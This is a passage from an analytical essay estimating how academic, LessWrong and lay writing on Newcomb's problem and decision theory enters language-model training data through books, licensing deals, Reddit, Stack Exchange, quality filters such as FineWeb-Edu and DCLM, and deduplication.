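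In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case, internal messages and testimony showed that Meta had also downloaded books from LibGen. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, largely because the plaintiffs had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. Neither case shows how many philosophy books the defendant's models learned from.

Pirate libraries also hold journal articles. Reisner reported in March 2025 that LibGen had more than 7.5 million books and 81 million research papers. Many of the papers come from Sci-Hub, the best-known pirate source of journal articles, which covers the humanities relatively poorly. *On the culture of open access* (2023) found that Sci-Hub had 63% of about 12.1 million paywalled publications from 2009 to 2020. In the category closest to philosophy, "Cultures and Cultural Production", it had only 41% of paywalled publications from 2018 to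 2020. Even a developer who downloaded everything on Sci-Hub would have missed many recent philosophy papers. The lawsuits were about books, so they provide little evidence about whether either company trained on articles.

### Books bought and scanned

Alsup found that Anthropic had also spent many millions of dollars on print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away, and Anthropic kept the digital files. Alsup ruled that this change of format was fair use too, since Anthropic had paid for each copy and did not distribute the scans.

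This removes most of the practical barrier to academic books. An AI company can cheaply buy a second-hand copy of Joyce's book or Lewis's *Philosophical Papers* without the publisher's permission. *Philosophical Papers* includes "Causal Decision Theory", so the company wouldn't need a journal subscription to get that paper. But Alsup did not publish a list of the books Anthropic bought, and a company that buys books in bulk might get few specialist philosophy titles.

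Other companies may do the same without saying so. Builders of open corpora could also buy books, but they could not publish the text of those still in copyright. They rely instead on collections such as Harvard's Institutional Books, whose public-domain works are nearly all too old to discuss Newcomb's problem.

### Publishers' licences

Academic publishers have also begun to sell access directly. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, signed a $10 million deal with Microsoft in 2024. The deal covers Taylor & Francis content, including Routledge journals, according to Times Higher Education, and authors complained that nobody had told them. Informa sold $75 million of data access in total in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025).

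Wiley earned $23 million from AI licences in its 2024 financial year, about $40 million in 2025 and $49 million in 2026, according to *Wiley Expects AI Sales to Multiply* (Hershberger, 2026). Only $8 million of the 2026 figure was recurring revenue, which Wiley expects to double or triple in the following year.

Oxford University Press confirmed to The Bookseller that it had AI partnerships. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* lists it along with Wiley, Sage and De Gruyter Brill. Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI* explains that some publishers license everyone's work without asking, while others let each author choose. Letting authors choose could leave out older writing, because authors who have died cannot opt in and their heirs may be hard to find.

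The announcements give the sums paid but don't list the titles covered. Microsoft's licence might include the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, and with it Lewis's article, but it covers only part of the Taylor & Francis library, and a scholarly society owns that journal. Wiley's licences could include *Noûs*, and Oxford's could include *Mind*. None of these deals covers the Springer journals, which publish a large part of recent decision theory, although many of their newer papers are free anyway. Developers also don't have to train on everything they license.

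### Open and closed models

Paywalls now keep academic decision theory out of open corpora more than out of private ones. The Olmo 3 developers collected only PDFs that their crawler could reach without payment, and the Common Pile's builders also required an open licence. Open corpora have fewer copyrighted books than when the Pile included Books3. Developers who keep their training text private can add purchased books and licensed journals, and some have obtained pirated copies. At least Anthropic and Meta have obtained very large numbers of copyrighted books.

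For journal articles, access to paywalled text may make only a modest difference. If 56% of the literature is free, a developer with access to every article would have 1.8 times as much academic text as a perfect crawler could collect. If only 35% is free, the developer would have nearly three times as much. Real crawlers miss some free copies, so the gap should be wider in practice, and widest for older articles like Lewis's.

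Books probably make a bigger difference than journals, because few of them are free and each is long. Adding these sources does not add rationalist writing from LessWrong, since almost all of its text is already open to crawlers. A closed model is therefore likely to have learned from a higher ratio of academic to rationalist decision theory than an open model with similar web data, unless its developers gave the books and journals little weight in the training mix.

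## Casual discussion on Reddit, Stack Exchange and Hacker News

Lay writing about decision puzzles is mostly free to read but scattered over sites devoted to other things. People argue about Newcomb's problem on Reddit, on question-and-answer sites, in video comments and in off-topic threads on software forums. Nobody appears to have counted these discussions. Builders of open corpora report how much text they took from some of these sites, which sets an upper limit on how much of the discussion came from those sites.

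### Videos and podcasts

Many of the arguments start with a popular video. The Veritasium video prompted a reply from another YouTube channel, Minute Physics' *The Problem With Newcomb's Paradox*, and a critical video by the blogger felipec. Two-boxers in particular sent felipec a great deal of feedback, and he could not convince any of them. He then wrote an essay, *Recursive thinking, Newcomb's problem, and free will*, in which he blames the disagreement on a "cognitive trap". Readers argued about it on The Motte, a discussion site that grew out of a rationalist section of Reddit. A crawler could collect both the essay and the comment thread as ordinary web pages.

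For the Pile, Gao and colleagues collected captions written by people for 173,651 YouTube videos, which they found with search terms centred on educational topics. The captions amount to 3.73 GiB of text, or 0.60% of the mixture. They don't include the comments under the videos, where most of the lay argument takes place, and they were collected before the Veritasium video came out.

Podcasts reach the web as transcripts. In Very Bad Wizards' *Episode 307*, the hosts discuss Newcomb's problem and the Monty Hall problem. The hosts are a philosopher and a psychologist, but the transcript counts as lay writing because of its venue. It contains swearing, so C4's blocklist would have discarded the whole page.

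### Stack Exchange and Hacker News in the Pile

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites that publishes its users' posts as a data dump. Gao and colleagues took 15.6 million documents from 365 of its sites. They come to 32.20 GiB, or 5.13% of the mixture:

**32.20 GiB × 0.3436 tokens per byte = about 11.9 billion tokens**

That is 17 times as many tokens as the Pile's philosophy papers have. But most of the text comes from Stack Overflow, the network's site for programmers. Only a few of the other sites, such as those for philosophy, economics and statistics, would have much decision theory.

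Each document contains a question and up to three answers, all with at least three upvotes. Readers' votes therefore determine which arguments about Newcomb's problem are included, and a good answer posted late may be missing. The rule probably excludes a larger share of answers from the small philosophy site than from Stack Overflow, which has far more voters.

Hacker News is a forum where users share and discuss links, mainly about computing and start-ups. It supplied 3.90 GiB of text, or 0.62% of the mixture. That is about 1.1 billion tokens in 831,000 discussions, from October 2006 to September 2020. Users sometimes submit LessWrong essays, and the discussions that follow are lay writing about rationalist writing.

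The builders kept only one chain of replies under each top-level comment. Their software started at that comment, moved to the reply with the most replies of its own, and repeated this until the chain ended. If three people replied to a defence of two-boxing, only the reply that drew the most responses was kept. This method favours replies that started arguments over replies that settled the question.

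### Reddit users as selectors

OpenWebText2, the Pile component made of pages that Reddit users linked to, contains 17.1 million documents and makes up 10.01% of the mixture. It contains no Reddit comments. Pages had to pass a threshold of three votes, counted across all the Reddit posts that linked to them. A page that people link to often, such as Wikipedia's article on Newcomb's paradox or an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, could therefore pass even if no single post was popular.

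LessWrong essays and philosophers' preprints could enter in the same way, so lay readers helped decide which rationalist and academic pages the Pile contained. They also influenced Pile-CC, the selection from Common Crawl, because Gao and colleagues used OpenWebText2 as the model of good text when they trained its quality filter. OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC together make up 28% of the Pile's mixture. Reddit's votes may have helped rationalist writing more than journal articles, since few people share links to paywalled pages.

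### Reddit's own text in Dolma

The Allen Institute for AI included Reddit posts and comments directly in Dolma, the corpus for its first OLMo models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 377 million Reddit documents with 89 billion tokens, or 2.9% of the corpus. The text dates from December 2005 to March 2023 and comes from Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit.

The filters removed comments shorter than 500 characters (about 90 words) and opening posts shorter than 400. They also removed comments with fewer than three net votes, anything that users or moderators had deleted, and everything from 26,123 banned or sexually explicit sections of the site. The length rule alone would remove most quick answers to a puzzle, such as "I'd take both, the money's already there", and leave longer, more essay-like lay writing.

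The Dolma team tested three ways of turning a thread into training text: making every post and comment its own document, joining comments into dialogues, and keeping the whole thread together. Small models trained on separate documents scored best on the benchmarks, so Dolma splits its threads. This separates a reply about the two boxes in Newcomb's problem from the post that describes the problem.

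The table below shows how much decision theory each source would need to match LessWrong, with every source counted once. The figure used for LessWrong is 4.5 million tokens of decision theory, the middle of the best-estimate range.

| Source | Tokens | Average document | Documents needed to match LessWrong | Share of the source's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, in the Pile | 11.9 billion | 760 tokens | 5,900 | 1 in 2,600 |
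| Hacker News, in the Pile | 1.1 billion | 1,320 tokens | 3,400 | 1 in 240 |
| YouTube captions, in the Pile | 1.7 billion | 10,000 tokens | 450 | 1 in 390 |
| Reddit, in Dolma | 89 billion | 236 tokens | 19,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The first three are very unlikely to reach the threshold. One in every 240 tokens on Hacker News would have to be about decision theory, and Stack Exchange would need thousands of questions about it on a network mostly about programming. Reddit might reach the threshold. A hundred large threads with 190 comments each left after filtering would be enough, though the filters make it hard for a single thread to keep that many.

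### What Dolma's successors do

The institute's later models use much less of Reddit's own wording. OLMo 2 had a midtraining stage, a shorter round of training on selected text after the main training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model trained on a given text, reports that the high-quality part of that stage drew on five sources, which included Stack Exchange and Wikipedia but not Reddit.

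The Stack Exchange part had 1.26 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, and the developers repeated it up to four times in the largest version of the mixture. Questions needed at least three votes and an accepted answer, which is one the asker has marked as solving the problem. The accepted answer needed at least five votes. This rule suits programming, where a fix either works or doesn't. Someone who asks whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem may never accept an answer, so the rule probably removes philosophical disputes at a higher rate than technical questions.

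The midtraining data in *Olmo 3* includes "Reddit To Flashcards", a set of synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit material. It supplies 5.9 billion of the stage's 100 billion tokens, in 101 million documents. These average 58 tokens, which is enough for a question and a short answer but too short for an argument about Newcomb's problem. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another developer's model that was midtrained on the same 100 billion tokens, with a few of the science and reasoning sources changed in some versions.

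### Who can still collect Reddit's text

Dolma's Reddit data stops in March 2023, just before Reddit cut off Pushshift's access. In 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt to exclude nearly all crawlers that had no agreement with it. Common Crawl's later crawls should therefore contain little from Reddit, but its earlier ones still include Reddit pages.

Reddit tightened access again in October 2026, announcing that it would become a mainly logged-in site, partly to stop scraping. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that tests were to start outside the United States. Visitors who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for, but a crawler may not be able to reach many other threads from there.

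Reddit still sells access to its data. It expanded its partnership with Google in 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year, and made a similar deal with OpenAI later that year. It has sued Anthropic, which had no such deal. Closed developers therefore differ in their access to Reddit data, both from one another and from open developers.

Reddit's contract with Google is nearing its end. IT之家's *AI侵蚀流量* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* story from July, says that Reddit was considering whether to renew it. The headline of International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) overstates that story. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell 21% in August after it announced no new licences. An expired licence would mainly affect the use of future posts, since it wouldn't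 change models already trained on old ones.

By the third quarter of 2026, Reddit had more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer. Dolma's Reddit data has 1.4% as many documents. If the average post or comment has 30 to 50 tokens, which is a guess, the whole site has 0.8 to 1.4 trillion tokens, 9 to 15 times as many as Dolma's Reddit data. Open corpora mostly lack threads from after the Veritasium video, but a licensed developer could train on those too.

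This counteracts the effect of books and journals, which give closed models more academic text. Google and OpenAI can also add lay writing, so their models may have learned from more academic and lay text than an open model with similar web data. LessWrong's share of their decision-theory text would then be smaller, even if the companies had collected every page of the forum. But neither company says how much Reddit text it keeps after filtering.

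Stack Exchange is easier for open developers to use than Reddit because its users' posts are under the CC BY-SA licence, which the Common Pile counts as open. Open corpora can therefore include Stack Exchange's lay writing, which readers have voted on and sorted. The looser arguments on Reddit have become harder to get.

### Arguments that name no theory

In a thread called *Newcomb's Problem* on a software company's forum, a user is surprised by how much attention the puzzle is getting on r/philosophy. The user can't see why anyone would take both boxes, since that pays $1,000 and taking one pays $1 million. This is close to the evidential theorist's reasoning, but the post names no theory, so a search for "evidential decision theory" would miss it, although a search for "Newcomb" would find it. At about 40 words, the post would have been too short for Dolma if someone had posted it on Reddit.

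Replies in the Philosophy Forum thread *Newcomb's Paradox* are harder to find. One poster accepts the argument for taking both boxes but expects to leave with less money by following it. Another answers, "You will always have more money." This is the causal decision theorist's argument, but the sentence doesn't mention boxes or a predictor. A search for "Newcomb" finds the thread by its title, but it would miss this reply if a dataset's builders split the thread into separate documents, as Dolma's builders did with Reddit threads.

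The format of a corpus changes how much text a search counts, even when the words are the same. The Pile's Hacker News documents put the title above the comments, so one match adds the whole saved discussion to the count. In Dolma, a search for "Newcomb" might find only the opening post and a handful of the replies.

Better-informed lay writers also don't name the theories. The description of Vsauce2's video *A Problem You'll Never Solve* contrasts expected utility with dominance, the principle of taking whichever option is better in every case. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sorts people into one-boxers, two-boxers and "Wittgensteins". The Veritasium video is an exception, since Summify, which publishes machine-made summaries of videos, lists causal and evidential decision theory among the video's topics.

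*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* presents a different difficulty. Its author, who trained as a natural scientist, posted the essay on LessWrong a few days after learning of the puzzle from Veritasium. The site automatically rejected it under its rule against text written with a language model. It is rationalist writing by venue, although its author was new to the subject. The May 2026 crawl should not contain it, but the page is public, so a general crawler could still collect it.

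### How the definition changes the ranking

More of this writing counts under a wider definition, but it is hard to know where to stop. In *against newcomb*, the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) disputes a 2011 LessWrong post by the user SilasBarta that finds Newcomb-like problems throughout ordinary life. SilasBarta counts any situation in which you can be in line for a larger benefit only if you would accept some harm to yourself in particular outcomes. Keeping an unenforceable promise to your own detriment would fit, as would refusing to pay a blackmailer. thiagovscoelho considers Newcomb's problem too unreal to apply to practical situations. If SilasBarta is right, a Reddit thread about whether to repay an old friend belongs in the count.

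The order of the three classes depends on which texts count:

| What counts | Likely order |
|---|---|
| Text that names causal, evidential, functional or updateless decision theory | Academic and rationalist close together, lay third |
| Text about a predictor and a choice, named or not | Uncertain; lay could be first |
| The whole field of decision theory, as scholars classify it | Academic first, then rationalist or lay |
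| Any reasoning about a choice | Lay first, academic second, rationalist third |

The amounts are closest in the second row. PhilPapers lists 131 works under Newcomb's problem. At the lengths used earlier, they total 1.3 million to 2.6 million tokens, including paywalled text. LessWrong's 84 posts with that tag have roughly 0.5 million to 0.7 million. To equal the higher academic figure, Dolma would need to contain about 11,000 Reddit documents of average length on such puzzles, or one in every 34,000 of its Reddit documents. That is possible, but only a search that also finds discussions that don't name the puzzles could confirm it.

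Under the widest definition, which includes advice about what somebody should do, lay writing clearly comes first. If just 1% of Dolma's Reddit text were such advice, it would come to 890 million tokens, ten times the highest estimate for everything PhilPapers lists under decision theory, free or paywalled. This comparison somewhat undercounts academic writing, because the same definition would also include medical and business research about decisions. Lay writing would still come first, since Reddit is a small part of what ordinary people write online.

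These rankings compare amounts of text, not its influence on a model. Advice about debts and promises may affect how a model chooses, but it doesn't explain causal decision theory. The first two rows are the relevant ones for the dispute over whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, and lay writing could rank anywhere from first to last in them.

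## How quality filters change the balance: FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

A web page about Newcomb's problem usually has to pass a quality filter before it enters a model's training data. The choice of filter can greatly change the mix of academic, rationalist and lay writing that remains. Early filters compared pages with Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had linked to. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two filters from June 2024, use other standards, and builders of later datasets have borrowed from both. These filters apply to web pages, so academic papers collected separately as PDFs normally bypass them.

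### FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb is Hugging Face's corpus of English web pages, with 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. FineWeb-Edu is the part that a classifier rated as educational. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection method.

Penedo and colleagues first had Meta's language model Llama 3 70B Instruct grade 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. The model awarded the points one at a time. A page earned its third point if it was coherent, suited educational use and introduced ideas relevant to school curricula. The fourth and fifth points required material simple enough for grade school. Penedo and colleagues chose this level to avoid favouring highly technical pages, such as arXiv abstracts.

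They then trained a much smaller classifier on 410,000 of the grades. In this classifier, an existing model turns a page's text into a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts the grade from those numbers. They ran it on all of FineWeb, rounded the predictions, and kept every page with a predicted grade of 3 or more. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the corpus.

Under the instructions, a page can get a third point even if its concepts are too complex for grade school, so an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* could pass. But it is unlikely to score above 3, so a slightly low prediction would exclude it.

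FineWeb's builders kept C4's rule against curly brackets, which removed 2.8% of tokens in their test, so some pages with formulas may be missing before the grading starts. They apparently did not adopt C4's blocklist, which should help keep long comment threads in the dataset.

Penedo and colleagues also compared small models trained on FineWeb with others trained on FineWeb-Edu. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

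| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (peS2o) | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia articles on philosophy | 14.2 | 12.9 |
| Wikipedia articles on thinking | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |

The filter evidently keeps more text that resembles research papers and less that resembles Reddit. The evidence on philosophy is mixed because the two Wikipedia categories closest to decision theory moved in opposite directions.

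### DCLM

DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is a benchmark in which researchers compete to select the best training text from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's 2013 to 2022 archives. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe the contest and their own entry in *DataComp-LM*. Most people use "the DCLM filter" to mean the classifier from that entry.

The classifier is a simple program called fastText, which uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. Li and colleagues trained it on 200,000 examples of wanted text and 200,000 random web pages. Half of the wanted examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The other half came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example paired a question with its highest-scoring answer, which needed a score of at least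 5.

DataComp-LM removed spam and duplicates from its pool, scored the remaining pages and kept the top 10%, which came to 3.8 trillion tokens. Keeping 15% or 20% produced worse models. Using Wikipedia as the example of wanted text also produced a worse model, which scored 35.7 on the paper's main set of tests, compared with 41.0 when the examples were instructions and Reddit answers.

Reddit's voters therefore influence this filter, as they did the Pile's, but through the answers they upvoted rather than the pages they linked to. A plain explanation of why someone might take only one box is much like those answers, and closer to them in vocabulary than a journal article is.

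The DCLM results also give developers a reason to leave out separate academic sources. Li and colleagues tried replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv papers and computer code. This improved models trained on C4 and two other web corpora, but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM's filtered pages from 31.1 to 29.9. Following that result would exclude the arXiv preprints on decision theory. Olmo 3's developers still included a large collection of academic PDFs.

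### What each filter keeps

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how the two filters change the mix of web pages. They developed WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They used a very large model to label sample pages, then trained two small classifiers on those labels. When the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its labels more than 90% of the time.

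They labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens, from which they had already removed spam and duplicates. They then selected the 30 billion tokens that scored highest under each filter. Dividing what each filter kept of a category by what was there before gives a pass rate. For academic writing under FineWeb-Edu, the calculation is:

**(9.7% × 30 billion) ÷ (2.7% × 200 billion) = 54%**

The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other categories. Philosophy falls under the topic "Literature", along with literary criticism and linguistics.

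| Category | Share before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Pass rate, FineWeb-Edu | Pass rate, DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 54% | 27% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 63% | 29% |
| Question-and-answer pages | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 23% | 49% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 8% | 22% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 11% | 17% |
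| Literature (topic) | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 18% | 24% |

Each filter kept 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, an average pass rate of 15%. Comment sections have about three times as much text as academic writing in the unfiltered corpus, and two and a half times as much after DCLM. After FineWeb-Edu, academic writing has more than twice as much text as comment sections.

FineWeb-Edu favours academic pages, which is surprising because its builders tried to avoid favouring technical text. This may be because academic pages are judged mostly against shops, diaries and news sites, few of which would suit a classroom. It is harder for a journal article to get into FinePDFs-Edu, where it must rank in the top tenth of PDFs.

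These categories do not exactly match the three classes of writing. Knowledge articles probably include some scholarly encyclopedia entries as well as Wikipedia, which counts as lay writing here. FineWeb-Edu should therefore keep most lay text from Wikipedia but discard most lay text from comment threads. Academic writing includes abstracts, so part of its high pass rate may come from pages where the paper is behind a paywall.

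LessWrong pages could fall into several of WebOrganizer's formats. Under its published labelling instructions, a blog page counts as a comment section if its comments are longer than the post. The comments on LessWrong's decision-theory posts are on average about one and a half times as long as the posts, so a typical page would count as a comment section if the extracted text included the comments. Without them, it would probably count as a blog, or perhaps as academic writing if it was very technical.

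If the 4.5 million tokens of decision theory on LessWrong passed the filters at the same rate as comment sections, about 360,000 would remain after FineWeb-Edu and about 1 million after DCLM. The true figures could be much higher, because most comment sections on the web are not discussions of essays. The filters also score each page as a whole, so they keep or remove a post and all its comments together.

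Another experiment suggests that these pass rates are a better guide to FineWeb-Edu than to DCLM. Wettig and colleagues copied each filter's proportions of topics and formats, but picked pages at random within each category. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement on nine tests, but only 35% of DCLM's. Much of DCLM's benefit must therefore come from which pages it selects within a category, so LessWrong threads might pass that filter far more or less often than the average comment section.

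### Looking for individual sites

Nobody appears to have published pass rates for lesswrong.com or plato.stanford.edu under either filter. The nearest evidence comes from Marin, a project that develops language models in public, and concerns a different filter, MEDU. MEDU scores pages separately for groups of subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, a page by Christopher Chou, lists the sites with the most pages in the top 10% by MEDU score.

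The *Guardian* (288,374 pages) and Wikipedia (254,627) come first in the humanities list. Most of the rest are newspapers and magazines. Neither LessWrong nor the *Stanford Encyclopedia* appears in this list or the other four, which cover the sciences, social sciences, engineering and remaining subjects.

We can infer almost nothing about the scores of LessWrong and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* from their absence. Each list has fewer than 20 sites, and the last site on the humanities list, *The Nation*, has 50,751 pages. At one page per article or post, LessWrong and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* are both smaller than that, so neither could have made the humanities list even if every page had passed. Chou also noticed that the humanities and social sciences lists were very similar and left a note to check the instructions behind them.

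Measuring how much of each site's text passes the filters would not take much work. Wettig and colleagues scored every page in their corpus with both filters and released the corpus with its labels. Someone could select each site's pages by web address, compare their scores with the cutoffs, and add up the tokens that pass. The result would cover only the pages in that sample, but running the public classifiers on a full copy of each site would include the rest.

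### A worked example

Suppose the web contains 10 million tokens each of academic, rationalist and lay writing on decision theory. Suppose also that crawlers reach all of it and the model trains once on whatever the filter keeps. These amounts are invented, and they are equal so that only the filter changes the balance.

For the table below, I assume that academic and lay writing on decision theory pass at the rates measured for academic writing and comment sections, respectively. The rates for rationalist writing are guesses. I set them a little under twice the measured rates for personal blogs, on the assumption that LessWrong has more long explanations than most blogs.

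| Class | Pass rate, FineWeb-Edu | Tokens kept | New share | Pass rate, DCLM | Tokens kept | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 54% (measured) | 5.4 million | 66% | 27% (measured) | 2.7 million | 34% |
| Rationalist | 20% (guess) | 2.0 million | 24% | 30% (guess) | 3.0 million | 38% |
| Lay | 8% (measured) | 0.8 million | 10% | 22% (measured) | 2.2 million | 28% |

Rationalist, academic and lay writing each start with a third of the tokens. FineWeb-Edu doubles the academic share and cuts the lay share to a tenth. DCLM leaves the three shares fairly close, with the rationalist share slightly larger than the others.

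Rationalist writing's lead under DCLM depends on its guessed pass rate. If it passed at the 17% measured for personal blogs, its share would be 26%, behind academic writing at 41% and lay writing at 33%. The FineWeb-Edu result is much less sensitive to the guess. At the rate measured for blogs, rationalist writing would have 15% and academic writing 74%. Academic writing would lose first place there only if its pass rate were below 20%, which could happen if the classifier rated articles on decision theory as unusually hard to fit into a school curriculum.

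A larger share of lay writing would pass the filter in either case if more of it were on Wikipedia or question-and-answer sites. Those sites have much less on decision theory than LessWrong, so the comment-section rate is reasonable for a rough example.

### Whose writing passes

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) concludes that quality filters like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 favour text "written by a narrow, powerful sector of society". OpenAI's filter compared pages with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. The researchers ran a similar classifier on articles from American high school newspapers, and it gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

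*AboutMe* (2024) extended the criticism to ten filters, using the "about me" pages of millions of websites to find out who ran each site. Some of the quality classifiers worked much like topic filters, removing more pages from people with certain interests or occupations. Wettig and colleagues' results for FineWeb-Edu are consistent with this, since topic and format accounted for most of the filter's benefit.

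In FineWeb-Edu's documentation, Penedo and colleagues report testing their models on tweets from a dataset built to study African American English. For tweets in that dialect, perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, was 247 with FineWeb and 575 with FineWeb-Edu. For tweets associated with white Americans, it rose from 99 to 192, a proportionally smaller increase.

None of these studies concerned decision theory, but the bias they describe would probably affect lay writing more than academic or rationalist writing. Academics and regular LessWrong users mostly write in edited, standard English, while people arguing about Newcomb's problem under a video often don't. A filter could discard their arguments because of the wording.

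The builders argue that filtered text trains better models. In Penedo and colleagues' tests, FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. In Wettig and colleagues' comparison, models averaged 51.6% across nine tests when trained on unfiltered text, 54.2% on FineWeb-Edu text and 55.1% on DCLM text.

This is strong evidence that the filters help with such tests, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about whose writing they remove. The benefit also varies by test. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did slightly worse than the one trained without the filter on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Stricter filtering is not always better, either. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* cites work in which aggressive use of the GPT-3 filter made models worse.

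"Quality" here has little to do with what readers admire. Li and colleagues asked 16 AI students and professors to judge about 500 pages as good or bad training text. The filter that best matched their judgments produced a worse model than several fastText filters that matched them less closely. A filter can therefore give a well-argued forum post a low score and a mediocre summary a high one, and still select useful training data.

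### Mixing and rewriting pages

Some newer pipelines combine filters with control over topics and formats. Like Olmo 3's developers, Wettig and colleagues used small models to predict which mixture would score best, in this case on MMLU and HellaSwag. Using that mixture along with FineWeb-Edu raised the average score from 54.2% to 56.2%.

This could greatly change the amount of philosophy. Both filters increase the share of the Literature topic, but the predicted mixture cuts it from 4.9% to 1.3%. The same mixture raises academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9% and lowers comment sections from 8.3% to 6.2%. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent, so multiplying the two changes gives a rough estimate for each combination:

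**Academic writing on Literature topics: (1.3 ÷ 4.9) × (16.9 ÷ 2.7) = 1.7 times its original share**

**Comment sections on Literature topics: (1.3 ÷ 4.9) × (6.2 ÷ 8.3) = 0.2 times**

If philosophy pages were reweighted like the rest of their topic, academic pages would gain share and discussion threads would lose four-fifths of theirs. A decision-theory page classified as mathematics would do much better, because mathematics falls under Science and Technology, whose share the mixture increases sixfold. Olmo 3 also uses WebOrganizer's topic groups, but its proportions differ because its developers optimised for a wider set of tests.

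Other builders have a language model rewrite pages, which can save text that a filter would discard. According to Li and colleagues, an early method called WRAP showed that fairly small models could do the rewriting. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, from December 2024, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, about 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. NVIDIA had a model rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn high-scoring ones into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used rewriting to train its Kimi K2 model on the same knowledge in different words instead of repeating identical text many times.

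The questions and answers that Olmo 3's developers made from Reddit posts are another example. In each case, the training data can keep an argument but lose its original wording. A thread on Newcomb's problem might become a neutral summary of the case for each choice, with the jokes, insults and usernames removed.

Rewriting also makes the three classes harder to count. A summary of a LessWrong thread still has a rationalist source, but a search for the original sentences would miss it, and its length may be very different from the thread's. If the dataset's builders did not keep the thread's web address, nobody could reliably assign the summary to a class.

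The rewriting model can also add ideas that were not in the original page. For example, a model that had learned functional decision theory from LessWrong could insert it into a page that never mentioned it. DCLM's rules allow contestants to paraphrase pages, but not to use paraphrasing to bring in text that the model has memorised.

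## How removing duplicates changes the balance

When a LessWrong user asked where to publish text for AI systems to learn from, one person recommended posting it in many places. Another replied that multiple copies don't help, because the Pile's builders removed duplicates.

The user's post is available on lesswrong.com, on greaterwrong.com and on lw2.issarice.com, a minimalist viewer for the same forum. Bloom writes in *GreaterWrong Meta* that LessWrong users maintain GreaterWrong independently and fetch its content from the main site. The three pages have the same main text but different menus and comment layouts. If a crawler collects all three, how many stay in a corpus depends on what the corpus's builders count as a duplicate.

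### Four ways to find copies

The simplest method keeps one page for each web address. This removes repeat visits to the same page but leaves all three versions of the LessWrong post.

Another method computes a hash, a short code derived from a document's full text, and keeps one document per code. Changing a single character changes the code, so this method finds only identical documents, as *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) points out. It too would normally keep all three versions.

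Builders can also search for long repeated passages. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this with a suffix array, the kind of sorted index that infini-gram uses. When two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the researchers cut it from one of them. Such passages made up 7% of C4's tokens, even though Google had already removed repeated text. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared more than 60,000 times. This method would leave one full copy of the LessWrong post, plus two pages with only menus and scraps of text.

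MinHash looks for whole documents that are nearly the same. FineWeb's version lists every run of five consecutive words in each document. The overlap between two documents, *s*, is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs that appear in either.

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so the software gives each page a short signature. It applies a hash function that turns every run into a number, and records only the smallest. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*. The software repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into *b* groups of *r* numbers. If two pages agree on every number in any one group, it treats them as duplicates. They agree on a given group with probability *s*^*r*, so the chance of detecting the pair is:

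**1 − (1 − s^r)^b**

Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8 for FineWeb. At overlaps of 50% and 80%, that gives:

**1 − (1 − 0.5⁸)¹⁴ = 5%**

**1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)¹⁴ = 92%**

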